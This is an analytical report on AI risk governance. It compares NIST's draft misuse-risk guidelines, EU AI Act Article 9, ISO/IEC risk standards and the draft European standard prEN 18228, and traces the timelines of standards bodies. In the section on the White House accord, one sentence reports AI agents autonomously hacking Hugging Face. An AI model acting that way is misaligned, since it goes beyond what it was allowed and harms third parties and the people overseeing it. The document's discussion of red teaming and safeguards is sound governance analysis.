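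The company then plans how to manage the risk. It matches each dangerous capability with measures to reduce the danger, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and gives its evidence that they will be enough. The plan should include concrete steps for what to do if later tests suggest the measures are not enough.

The third objective, protecting the model from unauthorised access, applies only where necessary. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without the company's monitoring. The institute recommends limiting staff access to the weights and using controls that require two people to act together. Under one of the document's firmest recommendations, a company that learns of an increased risk of theft should "adjust or halt further development" until it has that risk under control.

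Under the fourth objective, measurement, the company tests the model during training, after training and inside a finished product. It can start with quick automated tests and move to slower, more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, because attackers will try to do the same. Red teams, groups that try to defeat the safeguards, need a defined task and a measure of success. The company's records should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat each capability test.

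The fifth stage is mitigation before deployment, when the company installs safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and chooses how to release the model. An auditor would probably look first at the company's record of why it decided that it had adequately managed the risk.

The sixth objective is to monitor for misuse after release and respond to it. The company might run drills for urgent incidents and pay bounties to people who find flaws. The institute also recommends a "safe harbor" for outside researchers, in which the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. This is unrelated to the statutory safe harbors in Ohio and Texas. The last objective is disclosure, by publishing regular reports and sharing verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

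An assessor could check much of this. For example, a company that wrote its first threat profile a month after training began did not follow the practice, however good the profile was.

### What changed between the drafts

The most useful addition in January 2025 was an appendix on measuring misuse risk, which explains what different kinds of test can show. In an "uplift study", people attempt a task with the model's help so that researchers can measure how much it adds to their abilities. A simple quiz can help show that a weak model poses little risk, because a model that fails something much easier than a real attack is unlikely to be much help in carrying one out. Passing the quiz is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since many attacks also require equipment, materials and practical skill. Some tests are suitable only for comparing a model with another model or with a human.

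Two further appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes states from organised groups and lone actors, and encourages companies to work with government agencies, which have threat information that companies lack. The institute released it with a note that some of its section numbers might not match those in the main text.

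The second draft also changes the scope of the guidance. The first draft already compared a model with the other tools available to an attacker, but in the second, the guidance applies throughout to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what existed before. A new section makes suggestions for eight other groups, including cloud providers, which can help guard model weights, and app stores, which can set terms of use.

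The institute also adapted the text to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The third objective in the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) was to manage "the risks of model theft", which makes little sense for a model whose weights are public. The second draft refers instead to unauthorised access and adds "if necessary". It still warns that developers have very few ways to withdraw weights after releasing them, and suggests offering the model through an online service first.

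NIST listed these changes when it announced the second draft, but did not mention that the institute had also removed the practice of setting risk thresholds. Under the first draft, a company would decide what level of misuse risk was unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat profile. The second draft also softened several nearby passages.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
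| Limit on risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match capabilities to mitigations |
| Release decision | Deploy only where the company has adequately managed the risk | Adopt "appropriate deployment strategies" |
| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment | Modify or delay the deployment |
| Safety margin | Gap between estimated risk and the company's tolerance | Gap between estimated risk and expected real-world risk |
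| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |

In the first draft, the safety margin was a distance from a limit, so a company needed a limit to measure it from. Under the second, a company can allow for errors in its estimate without stating how much risk is too much. Companies should still record that a deployment's risks were within their "risk tolerances", although none of the recommended practices now includes setting any.

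A reasonable defence of the revision is that a numerical threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, and the institute admits that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science. But a company could have stated its limit in words, and an outsider could then have compared the company's decisions with that limit.

### Which comments made a difference

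Some of the revisions match requests from outside groups. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the changes for open models are consistent with that. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents after release. The first draft had a practice for handling concerns from employees and contractors, and the second extended it to the public. The think tank also wanted advice on networks of interacting AI agents, but the main text of the second draft contains none.

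In its response to the first draft, the think tank IAPS proposed restructuring the objectives around the stages of a model's life. NIST kept its seven objectives and added a diagram that matches them to those stages. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, welcomed the first draft's list of difficulties, such as the immature methods for evaluating safeguards. The second draft includes a similar list.

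It is harder to link other commenters to changes in the draft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) came from specialists in biological threats, and the next draft had a long appendix on their subject. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, also responded to the first draft (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). But NIST did not credit any change to a particular commenter, and the institute may have planned the appendices anyway.

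After the thresholds were removed, Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the new supply-chain guidance but put risk thresholds first among the five changes it still requested.

### Three phrases from developers' frameworks

Frontier developers' frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. One is OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, which the company assigned to GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer following the second draft would support such a judgement with a threat profile, the tasks it tested, and a comparison of its testers' efforts with what an attacker could do. Outsiders could then debate the evidence, but they would still not know where "High" begins, because the draft requires only that the company have criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities. Two companies with identical test results could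 choose different criteria.

The draft gives more guidance on what makes safeguards "adequate". A company should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and should compare its red team's skill, time and resources with those of the attacker it expects. If five testers spend two weeks trying to use the model to attack a hospital network and fail, a gang with six months could still succeed. The company can compensate by giving the testers more access or an easier task. An auditor could use these recommendations to reject a bare statement that "red teaming found no problems".

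The draft still relies on the word "adequate". A company needs an "adequately resourced" red team to help show that its safeguards "adequately mitigate" the risk, but the draft doesn't specify how often the red team must succeed for the safeguards to count as inadequate. The institute concedes that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions, and that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request.

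The draft clarifies "before deployment" more than any other phrase, at least for public releases. It treats a limited trial, a general release, permission for customers to retrain the model and publication of its weights as separate decisions, since each gives different people a different kind of access. Developers, by contrast, often write as if a model has one launch date. Some of the work also has to start before training.

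But the glossary doesn't define "deployment". OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project concerned safeguards for large-scale deployment inside the company, and the guidance would give a judge little help in interpreting that phrase. The first draft connected deployment with actions that "increase access to the model", but the institute removed those words from the objective in the second draft. An appendix suggests restricting and monitoring employees' access to the riskiest models, but it doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

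### A term without its executive order

President Trump revoked Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) five days after the second draft came out. The order had directed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines of this kind, so revoking it removed NIST's instruction to write them and the official source of the term "dual-use foundation model".

The direct legal effect was small because the guidelines were voluntary. The institute had also cited two other grounds for writing them, the National AI Initiative Act, which it mistakenly placed in the part of the US Code that governs the Coast Guard, and a national security memorandum of October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the memorandum as enacted in its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* but marks the executive order as defunct. The draft's glossary also reproduces the order's definition in full "for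 the purposes of these guidelines only", so readers can still apply it.

The term "dual-use foundation model" is falling out of use elsewhere. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on government review of powerful models before release, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* shows that the newer term is "covered frontier model". A contract that uses the older term should include its definition, since no current order maintains it.

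In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following the administration's new term for AI. Its work has moved towards testing companies' models. In May 2026 it signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

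CAISSI is poorly placed to finish a long guidance document. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that CAISSI had $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. One director lost the job within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring more money and prominence, while critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings.

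### What an unfinished draft can support

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* has since listed the status as "processing consultation", and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by the end of 2026. Later documents in the same series address narrower measurement questions. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and NIST AI 800-3 covers statistical methods for analysing test results. Both could improve the evidence under the fourth objective, but neither replaces the other six objectives.

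The draft has little authority of its own because NIST has not adopted it, so a developer in Texas would struggle to present it as a recognised framework for the state's legal defence. It is more useful as evidence. Someone injured in an attack could use it to show that by January 2025 a government body had publicly described a precaution, such as testing safeguards against a well-resourced red team, so the developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. The developer could answer that the guidance never became final and that NIST wrote that the practices "may not be appropriate for all contexts". A court would probably accept the draft as evidence of what experts knew, but give it much less weight as evidence of what a careful company had to do.

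A company can give the draft more force by adopting it. If a large developer promises to follow it in its published framework, SB 53 would require the developer to keep that promise. The version named matters, because a company that cited the first draft would also have committed to the risk thresholds.

### The White House accord

The newest American commitments also use the word "standards", but NIST has no visible role in them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for "robust internal controls", including monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, as well as independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration announced no means of enforcement.

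Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 3 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. These are not technical standards in the ISO/IEC sense, because the companies write them themselves and need neither approval from a recognised body nor agreement from outsiders. Each company could therefore set a different minimum.

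NIST and CAISSI have no task under the published commitments. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, attended the meeting. Reuters reported in October that he had been helping to manage CAISSI at the Commerce Secretary's invitation. CAISSI's staff might therefore advise on the standards informally, but there is no public evidence that they have.

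The companies also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the internal standards are due. An auditor who starts work in early January will need other criteria, and could take a usable list of questions about misuse from the second draft. The draft would help less with the problem that prompted the accord. Duball traces the latest push for safety to OpenAI's agents autonomously hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the institute's guidelines cover deliberate misuse by people.

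## One term compared across the documents: acceptable risk

In their documents, all three bodies ask companies to keep risk at a level that someone finds acceptable or tolerable. But the documents don't share a definition of risk, so a company can manage it well under one definition while neglecting most of what another covers.

### Risk to objectives and risk of harm

ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. An effect is a deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, so a product that might sell twice as well as planned carries risk in this sense. Top management and any oversight body decide how much risk the organisation may take.

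SC 42 based its own guidance, ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2023), on ISO 31000, and kept its terms and clause structure. A company's governing body sets the "overall risk appetite", or how much risk the company is willing to take, and managers handle the rest. SC 42 added that developers should consider effects on fairness, privacy and human rights, and that groups outside the company can help define what counts as bias, though only as advisers. In a note, ISO/IEC also warn that some other standards define risk very differently, which often causes confusion.

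Safety engineers use a narrower definition of risk, found in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), which advises committees on how to write about safety. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, so good outcomes don't count. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. Tolerable risk, which the guide treats as a synonym for acceptable risk, is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

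A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. Because the public often takes "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong, the guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". It gives them much less help in identifying society's current values. It also lists what is achievable, the demands on the product and cost effectiveness as factors in determining tolerable risk, but does not rank them.

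Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does. The European Commission's slide deck *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) points out the similarity and contrasts this definition with risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The Act does not define harm, so whoever applies the definition has to decide what counts as harm.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework draws on both traditions. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. But it counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems regardless of the developer's objectives. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) cover only marginal risk, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes as the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

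| Document | Risk to whom or what | Baseline | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's objectives | The result the organisation expected | Its top management or governing body |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | People, property and the environment | No harm | A committee or manufacturer, in light of society's values |
| AI Act | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | No harm | The provider first, then authorities and courts |
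| NIST's framework | People, organisations and ecosystems | Not fixed, though human performance is one option | The organisation, within any legal limits |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Public safety and national security | What attackers could do without the model | The developer |

The choice of baseline can determine whether a system appears to add risk or reduce it. Suppose a hospital triage tool marks two in every thousand heart attacks as non-urgent, and nurses working alone would have made that mistake with three. The tool adds a risk of two in a thousand if the baseline is no harm, but reduces risk if the baseline is the nurses' record. The AI Act's definition of risk does not take that record into account, although a provider could still cite it when arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

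### Acceptable residual risk in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat these steps throughout the system's life, using data from monitoring after the sale. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool must address the tool's higher error rate for applicants over fifty, but not an employer's choice to advertise only in student newspapers.

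After the measures are in place, the residual risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and also for the system as a whole. The second test matters when several hazards affect the same person. A recruitment tool might slightly disadvantage older applicants, parents returning to work and people with foreign degrees. A provider could find each effect acceptable separately, but a fifty-five-year-old mother returning to work with a degree from abroad would face all three.

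The article also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds. The word "prior" is useful to an auditor because a provider that measured an error rate of 3.8% and then set its limit at 4% has broken the rule, even if 4% would have been a sensible limit.

The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called that criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A provider can nearly always do a little more, so it would never know when it had done enough. They preferred Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. The final text requires reduction "in as far as technically feasible".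 This answers only part of the criticism, because it excuses providers from impossible measures but not clearly from possible ones that are ruinously expensive. Cost might still count in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Article 9 does not make that clear.

*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), published by VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, explains that a provider may not market a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable. It also claims that Article 9 sets no order of priority among protective measures and that the European standard will supply one. That seems mistaken, because the article puts elimination or reduction through design first, then mitigation of risks "that cannot be eliminated", then information and training. This order closely follows the one in Guide 51, where warnings to users may not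 replace a safer design.

### Why the ISO risk standards did not fit

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2024 (BSI, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, 2024, title page). JTC 21 could have offered it to the Commission as the standard for Article 9. That might have looked promising in 2023, when Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements, and that the committee already planned European standards for many of the gaps.

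By May 2024 the assessment of the risk standard, ISO/IEC 23894, was much less favourable. The closing part of the European Commission slides, from its Joint Research Centre, listed four problems with that standard and the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standards' objectives and terms, including "risk", differed from the Act's. The standards also dealt with organisations more than products, contained more guidance than requirements, and left technical gaps.

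The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief from later that year, put most weight on whose interests the standards protect. International work on AI risk tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. In the recruitment example, a company that applied ISO 31000 competently could rank the age gap as a minor risk to its objectives, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool turned them down and so few sue. That ranking would be correct by the standard's definition, but it would leave the applicants no better off.

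Even with a perfect definition, ISO/IEC 23894 would have been ruled out because it contains only guidance, which the Joint Research Centre points out cannot support a presumption of conformity. The brief recommends other EU product safety standards as a model, although those give little help with fundamental rights. It calls for clear requirements on "processes and outcomes", and for tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that protective measures work, but not for fixed limits on risk.

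The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 then declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

### The draft European standard, prEN 18228

JTC 21 wrote its own draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228). Its scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An older summary, still on the draft's catalogue page in Slovenian, described methods for determining whether a set of measures would reduce risk to an acceptable level. The newer scope offers less guidance, but it at least makes clear that providers will have to decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

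The draft copies Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, including its reference to society's current values. Under that definition society sets the level, but under the scope clause the provider does. Several clauses appear to address this mismatch. One covers a management policy for establishing the criteria, and others cover the process for setting them, for individual residual risks and for the overall risk. An informative annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. In a note, the committee calls consultation "useful" for taking account of different views, and the definitions mention campaign groups and independent experts who could represent affected people. As in EN 18286, such notes do not oblige a provider to consult anyone.

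As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could fail a provider that had no criteria, but would find it harder to fail the provider of the recruitment tool for accepting an age gap of five percentage points if it had documented its reasons. Clause 4.4, which is not in the free sample, may restrict the provider's choice further, but the scope clause rules out a fixed limit.

The draft's treatment of rights creates a problem that older safety standards did not have. Its definition of harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. The draft also separates qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit "under any circumstances". A toaster manufacturer can accept a one-in-a-million chance of a burn, but it is hard to see how a provider could set an acceptable rate of interference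 with an absolute right. Yet no design can reduce the probability of interference to zero. The annex on criteria for rights is only informative, meaning it is not binding.

The committee also needs to reconcile its definitions of harm. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, damage to property or the environment is harm in itself. In prEN 18228, it counts only if it can injure people's health or interfere with their rights, although the same draft defines a serious incident to include "serious harm to property". A provider following both standards would have to keep two lists of harms or use the longer one for both.

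The companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains another test of acceptability. It takes its definition of a system "presenting a risk" from the EU's market surveillance law. The definition covers products that could harm people beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable", including through dangers the provider never identified. Authorities, who also have no number to work from, apply this test to systems already on sale, so they could reject a five-point age gap that the provider had accepted.

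At the end of 2026, prEN 18228 was still a draft. On 7 May, CEN opened the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The Finnish standards body took comments until 9 July (SFS, 2026), and the German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN forecasts publication for 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's standardisation request expires. Until JTC 21 completes the standard and the Commission cites it, no provider can claim a presumption of conformity with Article 9.

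### An illustration: a fraud attempt that succeeds more often

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals send 100,000 fraudulent messages a year, and 2% of them succeed, with an average loss of €1,000. A new language model helps the criminals write more convincing messages, and the success rate rises to 3%. The number of successful frauds grows from 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and the total loss from €2 million to €3 million.

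Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, the developer assesses risk against its own objectives. If it expects €5 million in revenue from the model and €100,000 in legal costs from the frauds, the expected effect is strongly positive. The thousand extra victims matter to the extent that they sue, complain to a regulator or damage the developer's reputation, unless the developer has made protecting them one of its objectives.

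Guide 51 would describe the risk as a 3% probability of losing €1,000, if stolen money counts as damage to property. The guide does not settle whether it does. The earlier rate of 2% is not part of the risk, but it could help in evaluating the risk, since the guide allows comparison with similar products.

The AI Act's definition also combines the 3% with the size of the loss. But Article 9 applies only if the model is part of a high-risk system, and an ordinary chatbot is not. If the article did apply, a provider using prEN 18228 would first have to decide whether the loss was harm. A lawyer could argue that it was, because the draft recognises economic interference with rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property. The provider would then compare the 3% with its own criterion. It would have to improve the model if it had set its limit at 2.5%, but could sell it if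 it had chosen 5%.

NIST's framework would count more of the damage, including the cost to banks that reimburse customers and the loss of trust in genuine messages. The developer would then compare this damage with its own risk tolerance. Under NIST AI 800-1, only the increase of one percentage point, or 1,000 frauds, would count, and only if fraud on this scale seriously threatened the economy or public safety.

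Measuring marginal risk is reasonable because it avoids blaming a developer for crimes that would have happened anyway. But the result depends heavily on what other companies have already released. If a rival's model had raised the success rate to 2.9% a month earlier, the new model would add only 0.1 points, or 100 frauds. Ten developers in succession could each add 0.1 points and report a negligible increase, even though together they would have raised the rate from 2% to 3%.

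None of these documents determines whether the change from 2% to 3% is acceptable. Most give a procedure for deciding and leave the threshold to the developer. The answer has to come from the developer's own written limit, a contract that specifies a number, or a decision by a regulator or court.

### Whether a committee should set the limit

There is a serious case for leaving the number out. Engineers' training doesn't qualify them to decide for everyone else how many extra fraud victims to accept in exchange for a model that helps millions of people write letters. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe harmonised standards as long-established tools for product safety. Deciding how much discrimination to tolerate is a different kind of task, and arguably one for elected legislators. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators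 to give detailed guidance on acceptable risk, with real input from the people affected. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also calls for more guidance and for delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law.

The opposing argument is that nobody can check whether a provider has met an obligation that sets no threshold. As with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can mostly confirm only that the provider met its own limit. Letting providers set their own limits also penalises caution, because a company that sets a strict limit is more likely to fail than a competitor that sets a lenient limit for an identical tool.

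Guide 51 weakens the claim that committees are not competent to set limits. It allows a committee to carry out the risk assessment for specific, known hazards, and it tells drafters to specify measures that achieve a tolerable level of risk. Committees for household appliances have long set maximum temperatures for handles, which implies a judgement about how many burns are tolerable. But they had good data on burns, and hardly anyone disputed that burns were harmful. JTC 21 has much less data on discriminatory software, and its members would probably disagree about what counts as unfair.

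The two arguments are easier to reconcile for narrow uses than for general ones. A legislature or regulator could limit the age gap in recruitment software to one percentage point, and a committee could then standardise how to measure the gap. Elected or accountable officials would make the value judgement, and auditors would have a limit to check against. For a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, no such limit is likely soon. A court deciding whether 3% was acceptable could learn from the developer's records how the developer chose its limit, but would have to judge for itself whether that limit was strict enough.

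## How long consensus takes

CEN expects to publish the European standard on acceptable risk (prEN 18228) in March 2027, nearly four years after the Commission first asked for it. Experts spend most of that time writing a text that enough of them will accept, and the formal votes take only a few months.

### The stages at ISO and IEC

SC 42 follows the ordinary ISO/IEC procedure, in which the main votes belong to "participating members", the national bodies that have committed to work actively in the committee.

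| Stage | What happens | Needed to pass | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start the project | Two-thirds of those voting, and normally five members willing to contribute experts | About 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | Agreement in the group | No fixed limit |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, sometimes in several rounds | Consensus, or two-thirds in case of doubt | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
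| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | Two-thirds of voting participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, after translation |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no | As for the enquiry draft | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Staff edit and issue the text | No vote | A few weeks |

ISO projects run on schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO (2026) lists a proposed framework for describing AI systems on the 36-month schedule. A committee can skip the vote on the final draft if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

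Even a stage with a fixed length can take longer than the table suggests. ISO registered SC 42's enquiry draft on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, on 17 September 2025. Translation took two months, so voting did not open until 18 November, and it closed on 10 February. These dates come from two 2025 editions of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows both committees. The November edition also mentions a finished standard on transparency whose publication was held up by "important administrative delays".

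### The stages at CEN and CENELEC

A European project needs at least five national members willing to take part. A working group drafts the text, and the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026), the chair must first try for unanimity, then for consensus. If doubt remains, the members can decide by majority, but the committee must record any sustained opposition.

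The draft then goes to enquiry for 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in advance. National standards bodies collect comments, including from people who don't belong to them, and vote. The committee decides what to do about each comment and prepares a final text. Members then hold a formal vote on it, which lasts eight weeks. At this stage, CEN and CENELEC allow only corrections of obvious editorial errors and, in exceptional cases, changes to prevent a deficient standard. All other comments wait for the next review.

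CEN adopts a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries voting yes have at least 65% of the population of all voting countries. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes. For standards the Commission has requested, staff also separately count the votes of members from, broadly, the countries that apply the EU's single-market rules. If those members approve the standard by the required margins, it passes even if the full membership rejects it.

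National bodies normally have six months to adopt the published text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Commission decides separately whether to cite the text.

### Where the time goes

The enquiry and the formal vote together take 20 weeks if nobody extends them. Drafting has no such limit, and most of the delay on AI standards has occurred at that stage. According to the German record for prEN 18228, which CEN is developing through JTC 21, the project started in April 2024. The draft reached enquiry 25 months later, in May 2026. In December 2025 the working group was still finishing its review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", presumably requests to reopen decisions on earlier comments.

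In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21's secretariat told national governments that the standards were delayed because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out that the committee started work before the law was final.

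The Commission can also find a draft inadequate after the experts have accepted it. The working group on cybersecurity finished aligning its text with the other groups in the autumn of 2025 and sent it to the Commission for a preview. The Commission found that the draft needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the group began a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The Commission has since committed to assessing every requested standard before it goes to enquiry. This should save time overall, because a legal defect found after the enquiry could mean consulting 34 countries again.

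### From the first request to the first citation

The European Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. The Commission's replacement request records that they had reported "significant delays" by September 2024. In April 2025 they said the work would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

The June 2025 replacement request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the secretariat's slides. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. That is probably a mistake, because it would have left the committee only about two months.

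Only EN 18286, on quality management, met the August 2026 deadline. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January 2026, the approval stage closed on 11 June, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, a year after the working group agreed on the text. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es).

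Getting from the first request to an agreed draft therefore took nearly 29 months, and legal effect came 12 months later. Removing every vote would have saved only part of those 12 months.

### The shortcut of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that supervise all CEN and CENELEC committees stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. In mid-October, the boards told JTC 21 to set up small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed it to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

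The ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. The treatment of comments was new. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if JTC 21 skips the vote, it will address the enquiry comments "in the next version of the standards". Suppose a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a bias test missed older applicants. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 could publish the faulty test, the Commission could cite it, and the provider of a recruitment tool could rely on it until a second edition came out.

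MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several standards projects had asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They objected that giving the drafts to handpicked experts violated the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) identified the fast-tracked subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and advised clients to expect late changes and early revisions.

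CEN and CENELEC replied that the departure was "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). They said in their own statement that the small groups would consist of experts already active in the committee, that the working groups would see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 also prepared a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

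The reply is reasonable for each measure separately. A small group often writes a clearer text than a large one, and an open enquiry can catch the group's mistakes. Problems arise when both measures apply to the same standard, because the working groups would receive the draft only "for information and final comments", and the public's comments could not change the first edition. National bodies could still veto the standard, but they would have to choose between a flawed standard and a later one while companies waited.

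### Did EN 18286 skip the vote?

EN 18286 probably did not skip the formal vote, although the public record isn't conclusive. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June 2026, but a catalogue might show that stage for a standard that had passed on its enquiry vote alone.

The additions JTC 21 made after the enquiry are better evidence of a vote. It added a sentence to the scope and, apparently, at least two clauses. Under the ordinary rules, a draft with technical changes like these cannot skip the vote, and under the October measure JTC 21 would have saved the changes for the next edition. The dates also leave room for a vote, since the 20 weeks between the end of the enquiry and 11 June were enough for 12 weeks of work on comments and an eight-week vote.

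If members did vote, the first cited standard followed the normal procedure, so the objections to the shortcut do not apply to it. They could still apply to later drafts.

### The standards still in draft

ILNAS listed the main drafts in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still under development in October. Public information on their exact stages is incomplete. The table combines the ILNAS list with ETUC's newsletters and national catalogues, including that of CYS, the Cypriot standards body.

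| Draft | Subject | Latest stage on public record |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry opened in May 2026; German consultation closed in November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry by June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Working draft in December 2025; under development in July 2026 |
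| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Redrafting in December 2025; under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
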